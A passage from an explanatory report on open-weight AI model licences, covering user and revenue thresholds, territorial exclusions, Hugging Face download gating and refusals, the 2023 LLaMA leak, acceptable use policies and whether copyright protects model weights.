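- The same company may sell products containing the models in the EU, and its customers there may use them.
- A company outside the EU that has an EU affiliate may use the models, but the affiliate may not take part in developing or distributing anything built on them.

The second and fourth cases can conflict. Many American companies run their Dublin or Berlin offices through a local subsidiary, which employs the staff there. Meta says developers employed directly by the American parent may work on the model. Developers employed by the Irish subsidiary work for an EU affiliate, which is not allowed to be involved. A company in this position should check its employment contracts before it gives an EU team access.

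Meta invites anyone whose use the licence or policy prohibits to write in, and considers requests case by case.

### Kimi: from a credit line to a hosting agreement

Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, began with a much less restrictive licence, "Modified MIT". Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, reports that the K2 licence of July 2025 was the MIT text plus one paragraph. That paragraph requires a commercial product using K2 to display "Kimi K2" prominently in its interface if the product has more than 100 million monthly active users or more than 20 million dollars in monthly revenue. The company needs no permission and pays nothing.

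The licence for Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model released in July 2026, no longer has MIT in its name. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* keeps the credit line at the same thresholds and adds a rule for companies that sell access to models. If the licensee or any affiliate runs a "Model as a Service" business and the group's revenue exceeds 20 million dollars over any 12 consecutive months, the licensee needs a separate agreement with Moonshot AI before using K3 for any commercial purpose.

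"Model as a Service" means giving outsiders access to a language model with meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data, for example through an API (a way for other programs to send it requests). An app with a built-in K3 feature doesn't count, and neither does a service that only relays requests to models hosted elsewhere.

The definition covers any language model and the revenue figure covers the whole group, so a cloud company above the revenue threshold that sells access to other models but not to K3 would still need an agreement before using K3 in its own customer chatbot. Unlike Meta's user test, the revenue test has no fixed date, so a company can be free to use K3 this year and need an agreement next year, when its sales pass the threshold.

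The newsletter Interconnected called the threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. That seems intentional, because the rule affects companies that would compete with Moonshot AI at selling K3, not ordinary businesses. A second exemption removes both the agreement and the credit line for internal use and for K3 accessed through Moonshot AI or its certified partners. The clause hasn't kept other hosts out, as Willison found seven providers already offering the model through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot AI's own prices. He also credits the company with consistently calling K3 "open weight" and never "open source".

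### MiniMax: three releases and four sets of terms

MiniMax, another Chinese developer, changed the licence label on the Hub page for its M2 model from `mit` to `modified-mit` (rogeryoungh, *Update LICENSE*).

The licence for M2.7, MiniMax's *Non-Commercial License* (2026), is stricter. It allows non-commercial use on MIT-like terms and bans commercial use without prior written authorisation. It defines commercial use as any use "primarily intended for commercial advantage or monetary compensation", including paid products that rely on the model and fine-tuned versions deployed for business. It also lists free uses, such as personal use on one's own hardware for coding and developing applications, and research by non-profit bodies.

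Those two provisions don't settle whether writing a commercial application with M2.7 needs permission, a question a user raised in the Hub discussion *license*. The model wouldn't be part of the product, and coding at home is on the list of free uses. But the list allows it for "personal purposes", and someone who codes for money is plainly seeking commercial advantage. On balance, a freelancer should assume that paid work needs authorisation.

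MiniMax's licence for M3 still limits the basic grant to non-commercial purposes, but a business may use the model if it displays "Built with MiniMax M3" and sends the company a one-time email. If the products that use M3 earn more than 20 million dollars a year, the business needs written authorisation first. Because the threshold counts only revenue from those products, a large bank could try M3 in one small paid service without the authorisation that a threshold on group revenue would have required.

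### Stability AI: a limit that can end the licence

Stability AI, the developer of the Stable Diffusion image generators, set a much lower limit that applies continuously. Its community licence, published in July 2024, requires commercial users to register with the company (Stability AI, 2024). If at any time the user and its affiliates together make more than one million dollars in annual revenue, all licences under the agreement end on that date, even if none of the money came from the model. The user can apply for an enterprise licence, which Stability AI may refuse.

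The revenue limit matters most to a growing start-up. A company with 900,000 dollars in revenue that signs one large customer could lose the right to run its own product on the day its revenue passes the limit. It should negotiate the enterprise licence before then, while it can still reject the terms and switch models.

Stability AI's licence is more precise than Meta's in some other parts. It defines an affiliate as a company linked by more than 50 per cent of the voting interests, so a minority investor's revenue doesn't count. Its indemnity covers only use or distribution that violates the agreement. It is stricter than Llama 4's licence on outputs, because it bans using them to create or improve any foundational generative model other than Stability AI's models and their derivatives. It also counts a company's internal operations as commercial, while Kimi K3's licence exempts them.

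### Licences that stop at a border

Meta's exclusion depends on where the licensee is based, while the licence for the image model HunyuanImage 3.0 (Tencent, 2025) depends on where the model is used. Tencent's licence doesn't apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea, and it forbids anyone to use, distribute or display the model or its outputs there. An American company may sell customers in the EU a product containing Llama 4, but it may not offer them one containing HunyuanImage 3.0 or show them images the model generated. A British designer could use the model on a work trip to Tokyo, but could not use or display the images back in Britain.

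The rule on outputs is surprising, because Tencent claims no rights in them under the same licence, so it can hardly sue over the pictures as their owner. It would have to rely on the user's promise in the agreement, which a European who received a picture without accepting the agreement never made.

Tencent copied Meta's user test with a lower limit. A licensee whose products had more than 100 million monthly active users in the month before the release, August 2025, needs a separate licence, which Tencent may refuse. The clause doesn't mention affiliates, so a small subsidiary of a large group may pass Tencent's test but fail Meta's. The licence also bans using outputs to improve other AI models and sends disputes to the courts of Hong Kong. Anyone offering a service must disclose its legal name and state that Tencent isn't affiliated with it. Tencent released its newer text model, Hy3,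 under Apache 2.0, so none of these terms apply to it.

MiniMax excluded even more places from the licence for its video model H3. According to the definition Shinku quotes in *People in the United States of America can't use this model*, they are the European Union, the United Kingdom, South Korea and the United States. MiniMax's *Q&A About License* attributes the American exclusion to the company's copyright litigation with Hollywood studios and the others to unsettled rules on generated video. The company still sells access to H3 through its API worldwide, arguing that it can apply safeguards on its own servers but loses control once people have the weights. MiniMax says the exclusion isn't meant to be permanent, and people in the excluded places can apply for a formal licence.

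One user in the same discussion remarked that nothing stops people in the excluded countries from downloading the files, so only companies will comply. This is largely right, and it applies to every territorial clause on ungated weights. The clause still matters to a business, because investors, customers and insurers ask about licences. Another user pointed out that the application form requires a company name, which leaves hobbyists with nothing to enter.

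### Gemma before version 4

Google released its Gemma models under its own *Gemma Terms of Use* until Gemma 4 moved to Apache 2.0. The terms set no user or revenue limit and exclude no territory. The clause that drew attention, section 3.2, bans the uses on a separate list and reserves Google's right to restrict, "remotely or otherwise", any usage it reasonably believes breaks the terms.

Google's right to restrict use remotely has little practical effect on downloaded weights, because Google can't switch off a file on somebody else's computer. It matters more for Gemma running on Google's own cloud. The clause is still a legal risk for any product covered by it, because Google can declare the use over if it reasonably believes the terms have been breached, without first proving it. These terms still apply to the older models, and Gemma 4's Apache 2.0 licence doesn't extend to Gemma 3.

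### What triggers each limit, and who decides

| Licence | Trigger | Consequence | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Group had over 700 million monthly users in March 2025 | No rights without a separate licence | Meta, at its sole discretion |
| Llama 4 | Licensee based in the EU | No rights in the multimodal models | Meta, on request |
| Kimi K2 and K3 | Product has over 100 million monthly users or over $20 million monthly revenue | Model's name on the interface | Nobody; the duty is automatic |
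| Kimi K3 | Group sells model access and earns over $20 million in any 12 months | Separate agreement before commercial use | Moonshot AI |
| MiniMax M2.7 | Any commercial use | Written authorisation first | MiniMax |
| MiniMax M3 | Commercial use in products earning up to $20 million a year | Credit line and one email | Nobody; the duty is automatic |
| MiniMax M3 | Commercial use in products earning over $20 million a year | Credit line and written authorisation | MiniMax |
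| MiniMax H3 | Use from the EU, UK, South Korea or US | Formal licence needed | MiniMax, on application |
| Stability AI (2024) | Group revenue over $1 million a year, at any time | All licences end that day | Stability AI, at its sole discretion |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 | Licensee had over 100 million monthly users in August 2025 | No rights without a separate licence | Tencent, at its sole discretion |
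| HunyuanImage 3.0 | Use in the EU, UK or South Korea | No licence | The licence offers no way to apply |
| Gemma 1 to 3 | Use that Google reasonably believes breaks the terms | Google may restrict it | Google |

### One firm, two licences and two addresses

Suppose a firm in Toronto runs a photo app with 40 million monthly users, and a US affiliate runs a messaging service with 690 million. The firm wants the app to describe users' photos to them and is choosing between Llama 4 and Kimi K3, which both accept images.

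For Llama 4, the firm needs the figures for March 2025. If they were the same then, the total is 730 million, which is over the limit, and the firm has no licence until Meta grants one, even though its own app has only 40 million users. If at least 30 million of those users also use the messaging service, the group has at most 700 million different users and is within the limit. But the licence doesn't say how to count people who use both products, so the firm should ask Meta and not rely on the overlap. If the group had 650 million users in March 2025 and grew to 730 million afterwards, the firm has its licence and doesn't need to ask Meta for one.

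For Kimi K3, the affiliate's users don't matter, because the credit line depends on the product that uses the model. The app's 40 million users are well under the 100 million threshold, so it would have to show "Kimi K3" only if its revenue passed 20 million dollars a month, or 50 cents per user. The hosting rule covers the whole group, whose revenue surely exceeds 20 million dollars a year, since that is less than three cents for each of its 730 million users. The photo app therefore needs Moonshot AI's agreement if any company in the group sells access to language models, for example through a small cloud business at the messaging company. Otherwise the firm can go ahead.

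If the firm were based in Paris, Llama 4 would not be available to it, whatever its user count, because its principal place of business would be in the European Union. Its American affiliate could ask Meta for a licence, build the feature and offer it to people in France under the affiliate's own name. The Paris firm's staff could use that product, but Meta reads the licence as barring the firm from helping to develop or distribute it, which probably rules out putting it in the photo app. The Kimi K3 licence has no territorial clause, so the answer for that model is the same in Paris as in Toronto.

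## Passing a download gate: how gating works, whom it keeps out and what it costs

If the Toronto firm chooses Llama 4, it still has to get the files, which Meta keeps behind a gate on the Hub. A firm can meet every term of a licence and still not get the weights, because the publisher of a gated repository decides who may download from it.

### From request to download

A publisher turns on the gate in the model's settings on Hugging Face, which offers two approval modes. Under automatic approval, the default, every user who shares the requested details gets access. Under manual approval, a request waits until the publisher accepts or rejects it. The publisher can have a script decide, so a person may never read the request. When Meta first released Llama 2, for example, users applied on Meta's own website, outside the Hub. Some publishers admit only people who have paid them elsewhere.

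The basic access form requires only consent to share a username and email address. Publishers can add their own terms and questions. For example, Hugging Face's *My-Gated-Model*, an empty demonstration repository, requires a certificate of training in research ethics. The form for Meta's *SAM 3.1*, a model that picks out objects in images and video, is longer than most. Meta asks for the applicant's name, date of birth, country, affiliation and job title, and records a location from the internet connection. The applicant must also tick a box accepting the licence and the handling of this information under Meta's privacy policy.

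A user passes the gate in four steps.

1. Create a Hugging Face account and log in.
2. Open the model's page in a browser, read the terms and submit the form. A script can't do this step.
3. Wait for a decision, if the publisher uses manual approval.
4. Download the files in the browser, or create a token for use in scripts. A token is a secret string that identifies the account, and the Hub refuses a script that doesn't supply one.

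Access always goes to individual users, so if five engineers at a company want to download a model from the Hub, each must apply. Publishers with a paid plan can group several models in a collection with a single gate. According to Hugging Face's *Gating Group Collections*, one approval then covers every model and dataset in the collection, including those added later. One rejection likewise denies the user access to the whole collection.

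Each request has a status, which the publisher can change at any time. By October 2026 Hugging Face had added a fourth status, "reset", to the original three.

| Status | Can the user download? | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Pending | No | Wait for the publisher |
| Accepted | Yes | Download until the publisher changes the status |
| Rejected | No | Nothing on the Hub; the form doesn't reopen |
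| Reset | No | Accept the terms again and send a new request |

A publisher can also block everyone in the European Union, but only on a gated model. The Hub determines location from the user's IP address. This suits a licence like Tencent's for HunyuanImage 3.0, which depends on where the model is used. It is a poor fit for Meta's exclusion of European licensees, because a developer in Berlin who works for a Boston company is allowed to use Llama 4, but an IP block would stop the download.

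### What happens to the copies when access ends

A publisher can withdraw access without notice, even from a user it approved months earlier. The user can then no longer download the files from that repository, but copies already on their computers keep working because a model doesn't need to contact the Hub to run. Meta says it can't see what people put into a downloaded Llama model or what comes out, so it has no direct way to check whether somebody has stopped using it. Losing access on the Hub doesn't by itself end the licence, so it doesn't trigger the duty to delete Llama 4.

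The more likely harm is a technical failure. If a company's servers download the weights from the Hub every time they start, new servers won't work once the company loses access. If the licence allows it, the company should keep its own copy of the exact revision it uses, along with the licence and a record of who accepted it and when.

### Refusals and long waits

Users of the Hub ask about access far more often than about licence terms. *When Models Meet Users* (2026), a study of discussions on Hugging Face, counted 85 cases about permission to access a model and five about what the licence allowed. These counts don't measure how often publishers refuse people, since someone who gets in has little reason to post. The complaints below don't measure it either. They are self-reported, nobody has checked the applicants' details, and people who post about a refusal are not a representative sample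 of applicants.

In July and August 2026, several people asked Meta to reconsider refusals for SAM 3.1. In *Request for reconsideration / reset of rejected SAM 3.1 access*, liangzi001, an independent developer in China, reported being refused without a stated reason and then being unable to send a corrected application. The developer posted a public project page to prove their identity and intended use. Similar appeals came from hallowheart, who works on robotics at Harbin Institute of Technology (*Request for reconsideration of gated model access*); Issea-Occupia, an undergraduate at Xidian University (*Request for Reconsideration / Reset of Rejected SAM 3.1 Access*); and Tao, a graduate student at Beijing Institute of Technology (*Request for reconsideration of rejected SAM 3 access*). In September, a master's student at North China Electric Power University also asked Meta to reopen a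 rejected request.

Not everyone in these threads gave a Chinese address. In *Request to reset rejected SAM 3.1 access application*, zrcml123 wrote that the repository showed a rejection although they had never knowingly completed a full application. In *Access request review for SAM 3.1 gated repository*, chris16482, the co-founder of an Australian company, reported receiving no decision.

Meta gave none of them a public reason. One plausible reason is trade controls, the laws that restrict exports to certain countries, organisations and uses. Meta's *DINOv3License*, for another of its vision models, requires the user not to be a target of trade controls and bans military uses. In *reset of SAM 3.1 access request*, a refused applicant called stone0218, a developer at a media company in Chongqing, promised to comply with trade controls. The US government's Entity List, which restricts exports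 to named organisations, includes Harbin Institute of Technology and Beijing Institute of Technology. That might explain two of the refusals, but not the refusal of a freelancer who makes 3D characters and props.

*Access request FAQ*, posted by samuelselvan for Meta's Llama team, says Llama 3 is available worldwide "except in comprehensively sanctioned jurisdictions". It repeats that sentence to explain why Meta rejected a request, why people can't get access from China or Russia, and why downloads are blocked there. But the United States has no comprehensive embargo on either country as a whole, so read literally, the answer implies that Chinese and Russian users should have access and doesn't explain why they are refused.

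Some applicants suspect discrimination. In *Does the repo's admin discriminate against Chinese people?*, zyhang111, a user who had been refused twice, counted 28 rejected people in a Llama 3 thread and judged that 20 had Chinese names and four had Slavic ones. The count is a reason to ask Meta for its criteria, but it doesn't establish bias, because most of the applicants who read that thread may have had Chinese names. Testing the suspicion would require the number of applicants from each country and the share Meta accepted, which only Meta has.

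A self-taught student in France also reported refusals, in *Systematic rejection for Llama models access*. The student applied for several Llama 3.0 and 3.1 models for an online course, and Meta rejected every request, one of them in under 30 seconds. The student concluded that no human had reviewed that request, which is a reasonable guess, though Meta hasn't confirmed it. The student switched to a Qwen model for the course.

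Other requests stay pending. Meta says in its FAQ that a review can take up to a few days. The user rymanalu, who applied for Llama in January 2025 and completed both Meta's form and Hugging Face's, later had to ask whether the application was still in the queue (*Follow-Up Request for Llama Model Access Approval*).

Those two forms can lead to different decisions. In *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com*, one user had got the model through Meta's own website but was refused access on the Hub. In *Meta LLaMA model access granted but still restricted on Hugging Face*, another user, Shao, asked Hugging Face to copy Meta's approval across. According to replies in both threads, Hugging Face doesn't decide requests for Meta's repositories, and approval on one site doesn't count on the other. Someone who has the files from Meta's site may not need the Hub, but software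 that loads models from the Hub will still fail.

A publisher may reject someone over a simple mistake. *Model access denied* records a user who entered a university's name incorrectly and found no way to reapply. A Stanford laboratory that publishes several medical models described the problem from the publisher's side on Hugging Face's forum. It requires proof of ethics training and rejects forms with errors, but it found nowhere on the website to enter a reason. The programming interface accepts a reason of up to 200 characters, but the laboratory reported that applicants saw only the standard rejection message. The new reset status partly fixes this, because a publisher can now email the applicant a reason and reopen the form. Applicants still can't reset their own requests, so they depend on the publisher reading its forum.

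Anyone who needs a gated model for work should apply weeks before they plan to use it and check the form before sending it. The project also needs a second model in case the application is refused.

### Builds and replication studies

Software teams usually have a server that builds and tests their program whenever somebody changes the code. If the program loads a gated model, the server needs a token from an account with access to that model. Builds often break when the engineer who owns the token leaves the company, or when an outside contributor without access runs the tests. The error can be confusing because the same code works on a colleague's machine.

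The problem can also appear after an upgrade. Dell Enterprise Hub, a catalogue of models for Dell's servers, switched to software packages that download the weights at startup instead of including them, so the operator of a gated model must now supply a token at each start.

Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026) describes two changes in June 2026 that make this easier. Build servers can identify themselves without a stored token and read gated repositories that the user has access to. Companies on the Enterprise plan can also create service accounts, which belong to the organisation and keep working when staff leave. Somebody still has to pass the gate first in both cases.

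Gating can make it harder for other researchers to check a result. *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026) chose four open-weight models because the provider of a closed model can change it without notice, while downloaded weights stay the same. This is a strong reason to use open weights, but it assumes that the next researcher can get them. The original team's approval to download a gated model doesn't extend to anyone else, and a researcher in Harbin may be refused access that one in Boston is granted. Meta's download service has also stopped offering Llama 3.1 70B, and the company directs people to Llama 3.3 70B, which it describes as a high-performance replacement. That is good advice for most products, but a study of Llama 3.1 70B can't be repeated on a different model.

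### How much of what people download is gated

The best measurement comes from a study of 2.2 billion downloads by Longpre and colleagues, several of whom work at Hugging Face and could use its internal logs. They took weekly download counts from June 2020 to August 2025, counted at most one download per user per day, and dropped models with fewer than 200 total downloads. This left 851,000 of the Hub's 1.88 million models, which accounted for 97.6 per cent of all downloads.

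The logs don't record whether a model is gated, so that information comes from the 2,875 popular models mentioned earlier. This sample combines the 200 most downloaded models in each of 265 weeks and covers 49.6 per cent of all downloads. The four annotators classified the models as having no gate, a gate that requires only consent to share a username and email, or a gate with other terms or questions.

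In 2025, gates that only asked users to accept conditions accounted for 2.4 per cent of downloads and gates that also asked for information for 1.2 per cent, which together make the 3.6 per cent given earlier. The combined share was zero up to 2022. Longpre and colleagues conclude that gating is on the rise. That is true if 2025 is compared with all earlier years combined, but the evidence for a rise since 2024 is weak. Gates that only asked users to accept conditions had 3.3 per cent of downloads in 2024, so the total rose by at most 0.3 percentage points in 2025 and may have fallen.

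The 3.6 per cent figure covers only downloads from gated repositories, so it probably understates how many people use models that their developers chose to gate. A converted copy of a gated model has its own repository, with its own gating setting. One such copy, a compressed Llama 3.2 model repackaged for another program, was among the ten most downloaded models of the year to August 2025. Three organisations that mainly repackage other people's models together accounted for over 22 per cent of that year's downloads. The annotators would also have missed any gate that a publisher had lifted before they looked, and Hugging Face says that publishers commonly use gating to give early access before a wider release.

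Download counts leave out people who were refused access and people who gave up at the form. They are also a poor measure of use, because one download can serve a company's whole staff, while automatic tests can fetch a model repeatedly without anyone using it. Longpre and colleagues found such repeated fetching with OPT-125M, a small Meta model that a popular program's testing system downloads automatically. They describe their counts as a proxy for usage, better for trends than for exact figures. In August 2026, the page for SAM 3.1 showed 79,176 downloads in a month, so its gate lets many people through, but the figure doesn't show how many people downloaded the model or what share of applicants were accepted.

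### The LLaMA leak

The best-known failure of a gate predates most of these forms. On 24 February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, the first model in the Llama series, for non-commercial research. Researchers had to apply for the weights, and Meta decided case by case. On 3 March somebody posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The files spread through torrents, which let users' computers share pieces of a file without a central server. CyberScoop reported that somebody had also proposed adding a torrent link to the model's page on Meta's GitHub account.

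Meta's spokesperson acknowledged that some people had tried to get round the approval process and defended the release as a balance between responsibility and openness. The company then sent takedown requests to sites that hosted the weights or helped people to fetch them, GitHub among them. A takedown request asks a website to remove material that infringes the sender's copyright. It can work against a company with a legal department, but no company controls a torrent, and Meta had no list of the people who had already downloaded the files. (Whether Meta held a copyright in the weights at all is a separate doubt, which the next section takes up.)

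In *Runaway LLaMA*, the newsletter The Batch noted the irony that people with bad intentions would use the leaked files while careful researchers would keep to Meta's rules. Stanford researchers had just made Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, and they held back its weights while they discussed the matter with Meta. The Batch argued that openness did more good overall, since earlier open models such as BLOOM and GPT-NeoX-20B had led to much more benefit than harm "so far". That was a fair reading in March 2023, but those models were far weaker than today's.

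US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal drew the opposite lesson. In June 2023, their *Hawley Meta LLAMA Letter* (2023) asked Meta how it had assessed the risks before the release and how it was changing its policies in view of the model's "unrestrained availability". In July Meta released Llama 2 under a licence that allowed most commercial use. It kept an application form but opened it to the general public as well as researchers.

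### What a gate can and can't control

After the leak, nobody could treat a gate as a lock on the weights. It still has four practical uses.

- It records who accepted the terms. The publisher can download a file listing each applicant's username, full name, email address, status and the time of the request. This would help in a dispute over whether somebody agreed to the terms.
- It discourages casual downloads, because a form and a wait put off people with little interest in the model.
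- It gives the publisher a way to reach users, for example to report a security flaw or a corrected version. Downloads from an ungated repository leave no list of addresses.
- It lets a publisher admit a small group first and the public later.

The Hub confirms an applicant's email address, but the name, employer and country in the record are the applicant's own claims unless the publisher checks them.

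A gate also covers only one repository. People who download the files from a mirror, which is a copy on another page or site, never see the original form. Some mirrors are lawful. Meta's *SAM License* (2025), for example, allows recipients to pass on the files under the same terms with a copy of the agreement. The licence may well apply to someone who uses a mirror, but the publisher doesn't have that person's acceptance, email address or answers. A company that finds a model on a mirror should trace it to the developer's own release before relying on it, since the copy may be altered or lack the licence.

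### Verified access to the most capable models

Under verified access, a publisher confirms who applicants are, and sometimes what they intend to do, before they get the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by many experts, sets out several levels of access. A developer may offer only a chat application, let other programs send requests to the model, let customers train a version that stays on the developer's servers, or release the weights for download. The developer can cut off a customer at any of these levels except the last. Verified access falls between hosted training and an open download.

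Supporters of verified access argue that the download gate is a developer's last chance to keep a dangerous model from a malicious person. Once a user has the weights, the developer can't monitor what they do, and they can train away the model's refusals. If a model could help people break into computer systems, releasing it only to security researchers for a few weeks might let them repair weaknesses before attackers can use it. Approved users also have something to lose by passing on the files, since the publisher knows who they are.

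This reasoning works much better for small groups than for large ones. Suppose that each approved recipient has a probability *p* of leaking the files, through malice or a stolen laptop, and that the recipients act independently. The probability that at least one of *n* recipients leaks is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is one in a thousand, the chance is about 2 per cent with 20 recipients, 63 per cent with 1,000 and over 99 per cent with 5,000. One leak is enough to defeat the gate, because everybody else can copy the leaked files. The true value of *p* is unknown, but it would have to be tiny for a publisher with thousands of recipients to probably avoid a leak.

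Advocates of openness object that gates mainly exclude people who follow the rules, since people who would misuse a model can wait for a leak or use another one. Forms that ask for an affiliation favour those who have one. A student at a famous university is easy to verify, but a self-taught student in France or a freelance developer in China has little to show, however harmless their purpose. If the criteria are secret, nobody outside can tell whether a publisher is obeying export law or guessing nationality from surnames. Verification also requires people to give personal details, such as a date of birth, to a company they may not trust. Some critics add that a model behind a selective gate shouldn't be called open source, which a later section discusses.

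The weight of these objections depends on how dangerous the model is. If a single leaked copy could do great harm, a gate with thousands of approved users is too weak, and the developer would do better to keep the weights and offer hosted access. If a leak would be tolerable, as it presumably is for a model that outlines objects in photographs, manual review burdens honest applicants considerably and protects very little. Automatic approval would give the publisher the same record and mailing list, and the publisher could still apply any sanctions rules that legally bind it. Verified access is most useful between these cases, when a developer intends to release the weights anyway and wants a few dozen people to test them first. Even then, the developer owes applicants a reason for a refusal and a way to correct a mistake. The Hub now supports both, but publishers decide whether to use them.

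## Which restrictions bind a user: use policies, copyright in weights and the force of a click

Gated models account for few downloads, so most people who use open weights have probably never clicked to accept any terms. Whether a developer's list of banned uses binds them depends on where the developer put the list, whether copyright protects the weights, and what they saw before downloading.

### Where developers put the list

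A developer can put the full list of banned uses in the licence itself. BigScience, the research collaboration that built the language model BLOOM, did this in its responsible AI licence (RAIL) of 2022. The OpenRAIL licences do the same, and the image generator Stable Diffusion was released under one in August 2022.

A developer can instead keep the list in a separate document and make it part of the licence by reference. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* requires users to follow its acceptable use policy and links to it. Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* states that anyone who accesses or uses the model agrees to the policy, and links to the "most recent copy". Since Meta can change the page at that link, a company that builds on Llama should save the version it accepted.

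The weakest way to bind users is to publish a use policy beside a permissive licence. Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models but releases most of them under Apache 2.0. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) finds that neither the licences nor the model cards mention the policy. OpenAI also released its gpt-oss models under Apache 2.0 with a separate usage policy. Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, under Apache 2.0 in August 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). The hosting company Baseten says on its *Meta AI* page that a usage policy applies to that model too. If so, the policy has the same weakness as Qwen's unless Meta asks users to accept it.

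All the policies that Chae and colleagues compared ban illegal uses, harm to others and deception. They differ in what else they ban.

| Model | Where the list is | Further bans | Stated consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Policy that forms part of the licence | Failure to disclose; some links with third-party tools | Meta may end the licence |
| Gemma (before version 4) | Policy that forms part of the terms of use | Sexually explicit content | Google may restrict use |
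| DeepSeek (own licence) | Attachment to the licence | Military and "inappropriate" uses; some uses of personal data; some automated decisions | DeepSeek may restrict use |
| Qwen | Separate policy | High-risk uses; platform abuse; harm to minors | Warnings, removal |
| Stable Diffusion (OpenRAIL) | Licence | Medical and legal uses; some uses of personal data; some automated decisions | The developer may restrict use |

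Like Google's right to restrict Gemma, Alibaba's warnings and removals have little effect on somebody who runs the model on their own computer.

### Clear bans and vague ones

Bans on terrorism or on harming children are clear enough, and they mostly repeat the criminal law. Other terms are much harder to apply. The licence for Stable Diffusion 2 forbids uses that would "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others", which, read literally, would cover most political cartoons. OpenRAIL's ban on giving medical advice is clear but very broad, because it applies to a hospital that has tested its tool as well as to someone selling fake cures. Meta's Llama 2 policy bans only the unauthorised or unlicensed practice of a profession, so a licensed doctor can use the model.

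Meta defines critical infrastructure as whatever governments consider essential to society and the economy, such as highways, bridges, tunnels and utilities. In its example, the company that manages the electricity grid for the city of Burlington may not use Llama to help run the grid, but a company that Germany has registered as an operator of critical infrastructure may use Llama for work unrelated to operating that infrastructure. The restriction therefore depends on the task rather than the company. A utility could presumably use Llama to explain bills to customers, but it is less clear whether it could use Llama to schedule repair crews after a storm or to summarise alarms for the person at the controls. Meta also doesn't say which government's view of "essential" applies.

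Meta defines disinformation as false or inaccurate information that "is intended to (or does) mislead or deceive". The words "or does" extend the definition to honest mistakes. If a news site uses Llama to summarise a speech and an error in the summary misleads a reader, the site has produced disinformation under this definition.

Under Meta's *Llama 3.2 Acceptable Use Policy*, users also agree not to "allow others to use" the model for banned purposes. A company that offers a chatbot built on Llama could therefore break the policy when its customers use the chatbot for those purposes, at least if the company knows and does nothing.

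A model's refusals are a poor guide to its policy. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, found that models answered requests for medical, financial and legal advice although their developers' terms restricted such uses. (Peter Henderson is a computer scientist at Princeton and Mark Lemley a law professor at Stanford.)

### How many popular models have a policy

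Chae and colleagues examined the model cards of the 500 most downloaded models on the Hub on 11 January 2026. Of the 500, 425 stated a licence, and 307 (61.4 per cent) had a permissive one, usually Apache 2.0 (223 models) or MIT (63). Only 106 (21.2 per cent) referred to an acceptable use policy. Google's Gemma accounted for 17 of those, and the other 89 had custom licences that listed banned uses.

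The 21.2 per cent figure leaves out 96 Qwen models because Alibaba's policy isn't mentioned on their cards. Including them would raise it to 40.4 per cent. The lower figure is the better guide to what binds people, since hardly anybody can have agreed to a policy that isn't mentioned on the model's page.

The survey also found safety information in 376 of the cards, although the test was loose, since the researchers' keywords included everyday words such as "capabilities", "environment" and "interact". More popular models didn't have fuller documentation, and download numbers explained less than 1 per cent of the variation. The developer mattered a good deal, with Meta and Google using more of the keywords than Qwen.

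### Whether Apache 2.0 leaves room for an added policy

Chae and colleagues argue that a use policy published beside the Apache 2.0 licence conflicts with it, and that the licence often prevails. On their reading, section 2 of the licence grants broad rights without conditions, section 4 lists all the duties on redistribution, and section 9 doesn't require the user to accept anything.

They are wrong about section 9 of Apache 2.0, which deals with warranties and support. Their description fits section 9 of version 3 of the GNU General Public License, headed "Acceptance Not Required for Having Copies". The mistake matters little, because Apache 2.0 has no acceptance clause. Its section 4 also proves less than they claim. It sets out what recipients must do when they pass the model on, and doesn't stop the developer from making a separate agreement with a user.

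Section 2 of Apache 2.0 is enough to support most of their conclusion. It makes the copyright permission irrevocable and subject only to the licence's own terms. If a Qwen user does something that Alibaba's policy forbids, Alibaba can't claim copyright infringement, because it has already permitted the copying.

A person who holds a permission can still promise not to make full use of it, just as a shop that may legally open on Sundays can promise its landlord to stay closed. If Alibaba put Qwen behind a gate and made each user accept the usage policy, those users would have a contract with Alibaba as well as the Apache licence. Some might argue that the two documents contradict each other, and a court could well hold the confusion against Alibaba for choosing both. If a user passed the files on under Apache 2.0, the recipients would have promised nothing. Alibaba does not release Qwen this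 way today, so someone who downloads an Apache-licensed model can reasonably treat Apache 2.0 as the only terms.

### Whether weights have copyright

A ban written into a custom licence has more legal support than Qwen's policy. How much more depends largely on whether copyright protects the weights, and Henderson and Lemley conclude that it probably does not in the United States.

Henderson and Lemley's main reason for doubting that copyright protects model weights is that copyright requires a human author. In 2023 the US Copyright Office compared a person who prompts an image generator with a client who gives instructions to an artist. The person chooses the subject, but the machine determines how it is expressed. Henderson and Lemley think the same reasoning applies to training, because engineers choose the data and the method, but an automatic process sets billions of numbers that nobody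 picked individually. They add that American copyright doesn't protect a procedure, process or system, and that the weights are in effect the procedure that turns an input into an output.

Compiled software is the strongest counterexample. In *Apple v. Franklin* (1983), an American appeals court held that copyright protects the ones and zeros a computer executes, even though people can't easily read them. Henderson and Lemley answer that those ones and zeros are a translation of code that a programmer wrote, while weights are not a translation of human-written text in the same way. This is convincing for a model trained on web pages, but less so for one also trained on thousands of answers written by the developer's own staff. Even then, the developer would have to show that the staff's expression survives in the weights.

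They also consider three indirect claims to copyright.

- A developer could call the weights a compilation of its training data. But it rarely owns the data, collecting whatever is on the web takes little creative selection, and American law has no separate right in databases.
- It could argue that the weights store copies of works that it does own. Authors who sue AI companies also argue that models contain copies of their works, so a developer would be helping its opponents.
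- It probably owns the code it supplies for running the model. Users can run the weights with other software.

Other scholars have also questioned whether copyright protects weights under Canadian and European law. Chae and colleagues (2026) think protection unlikely too, but found no settled precedent. A company that uses open weights should therefore plan for both possibilities.

### Conditions and promises

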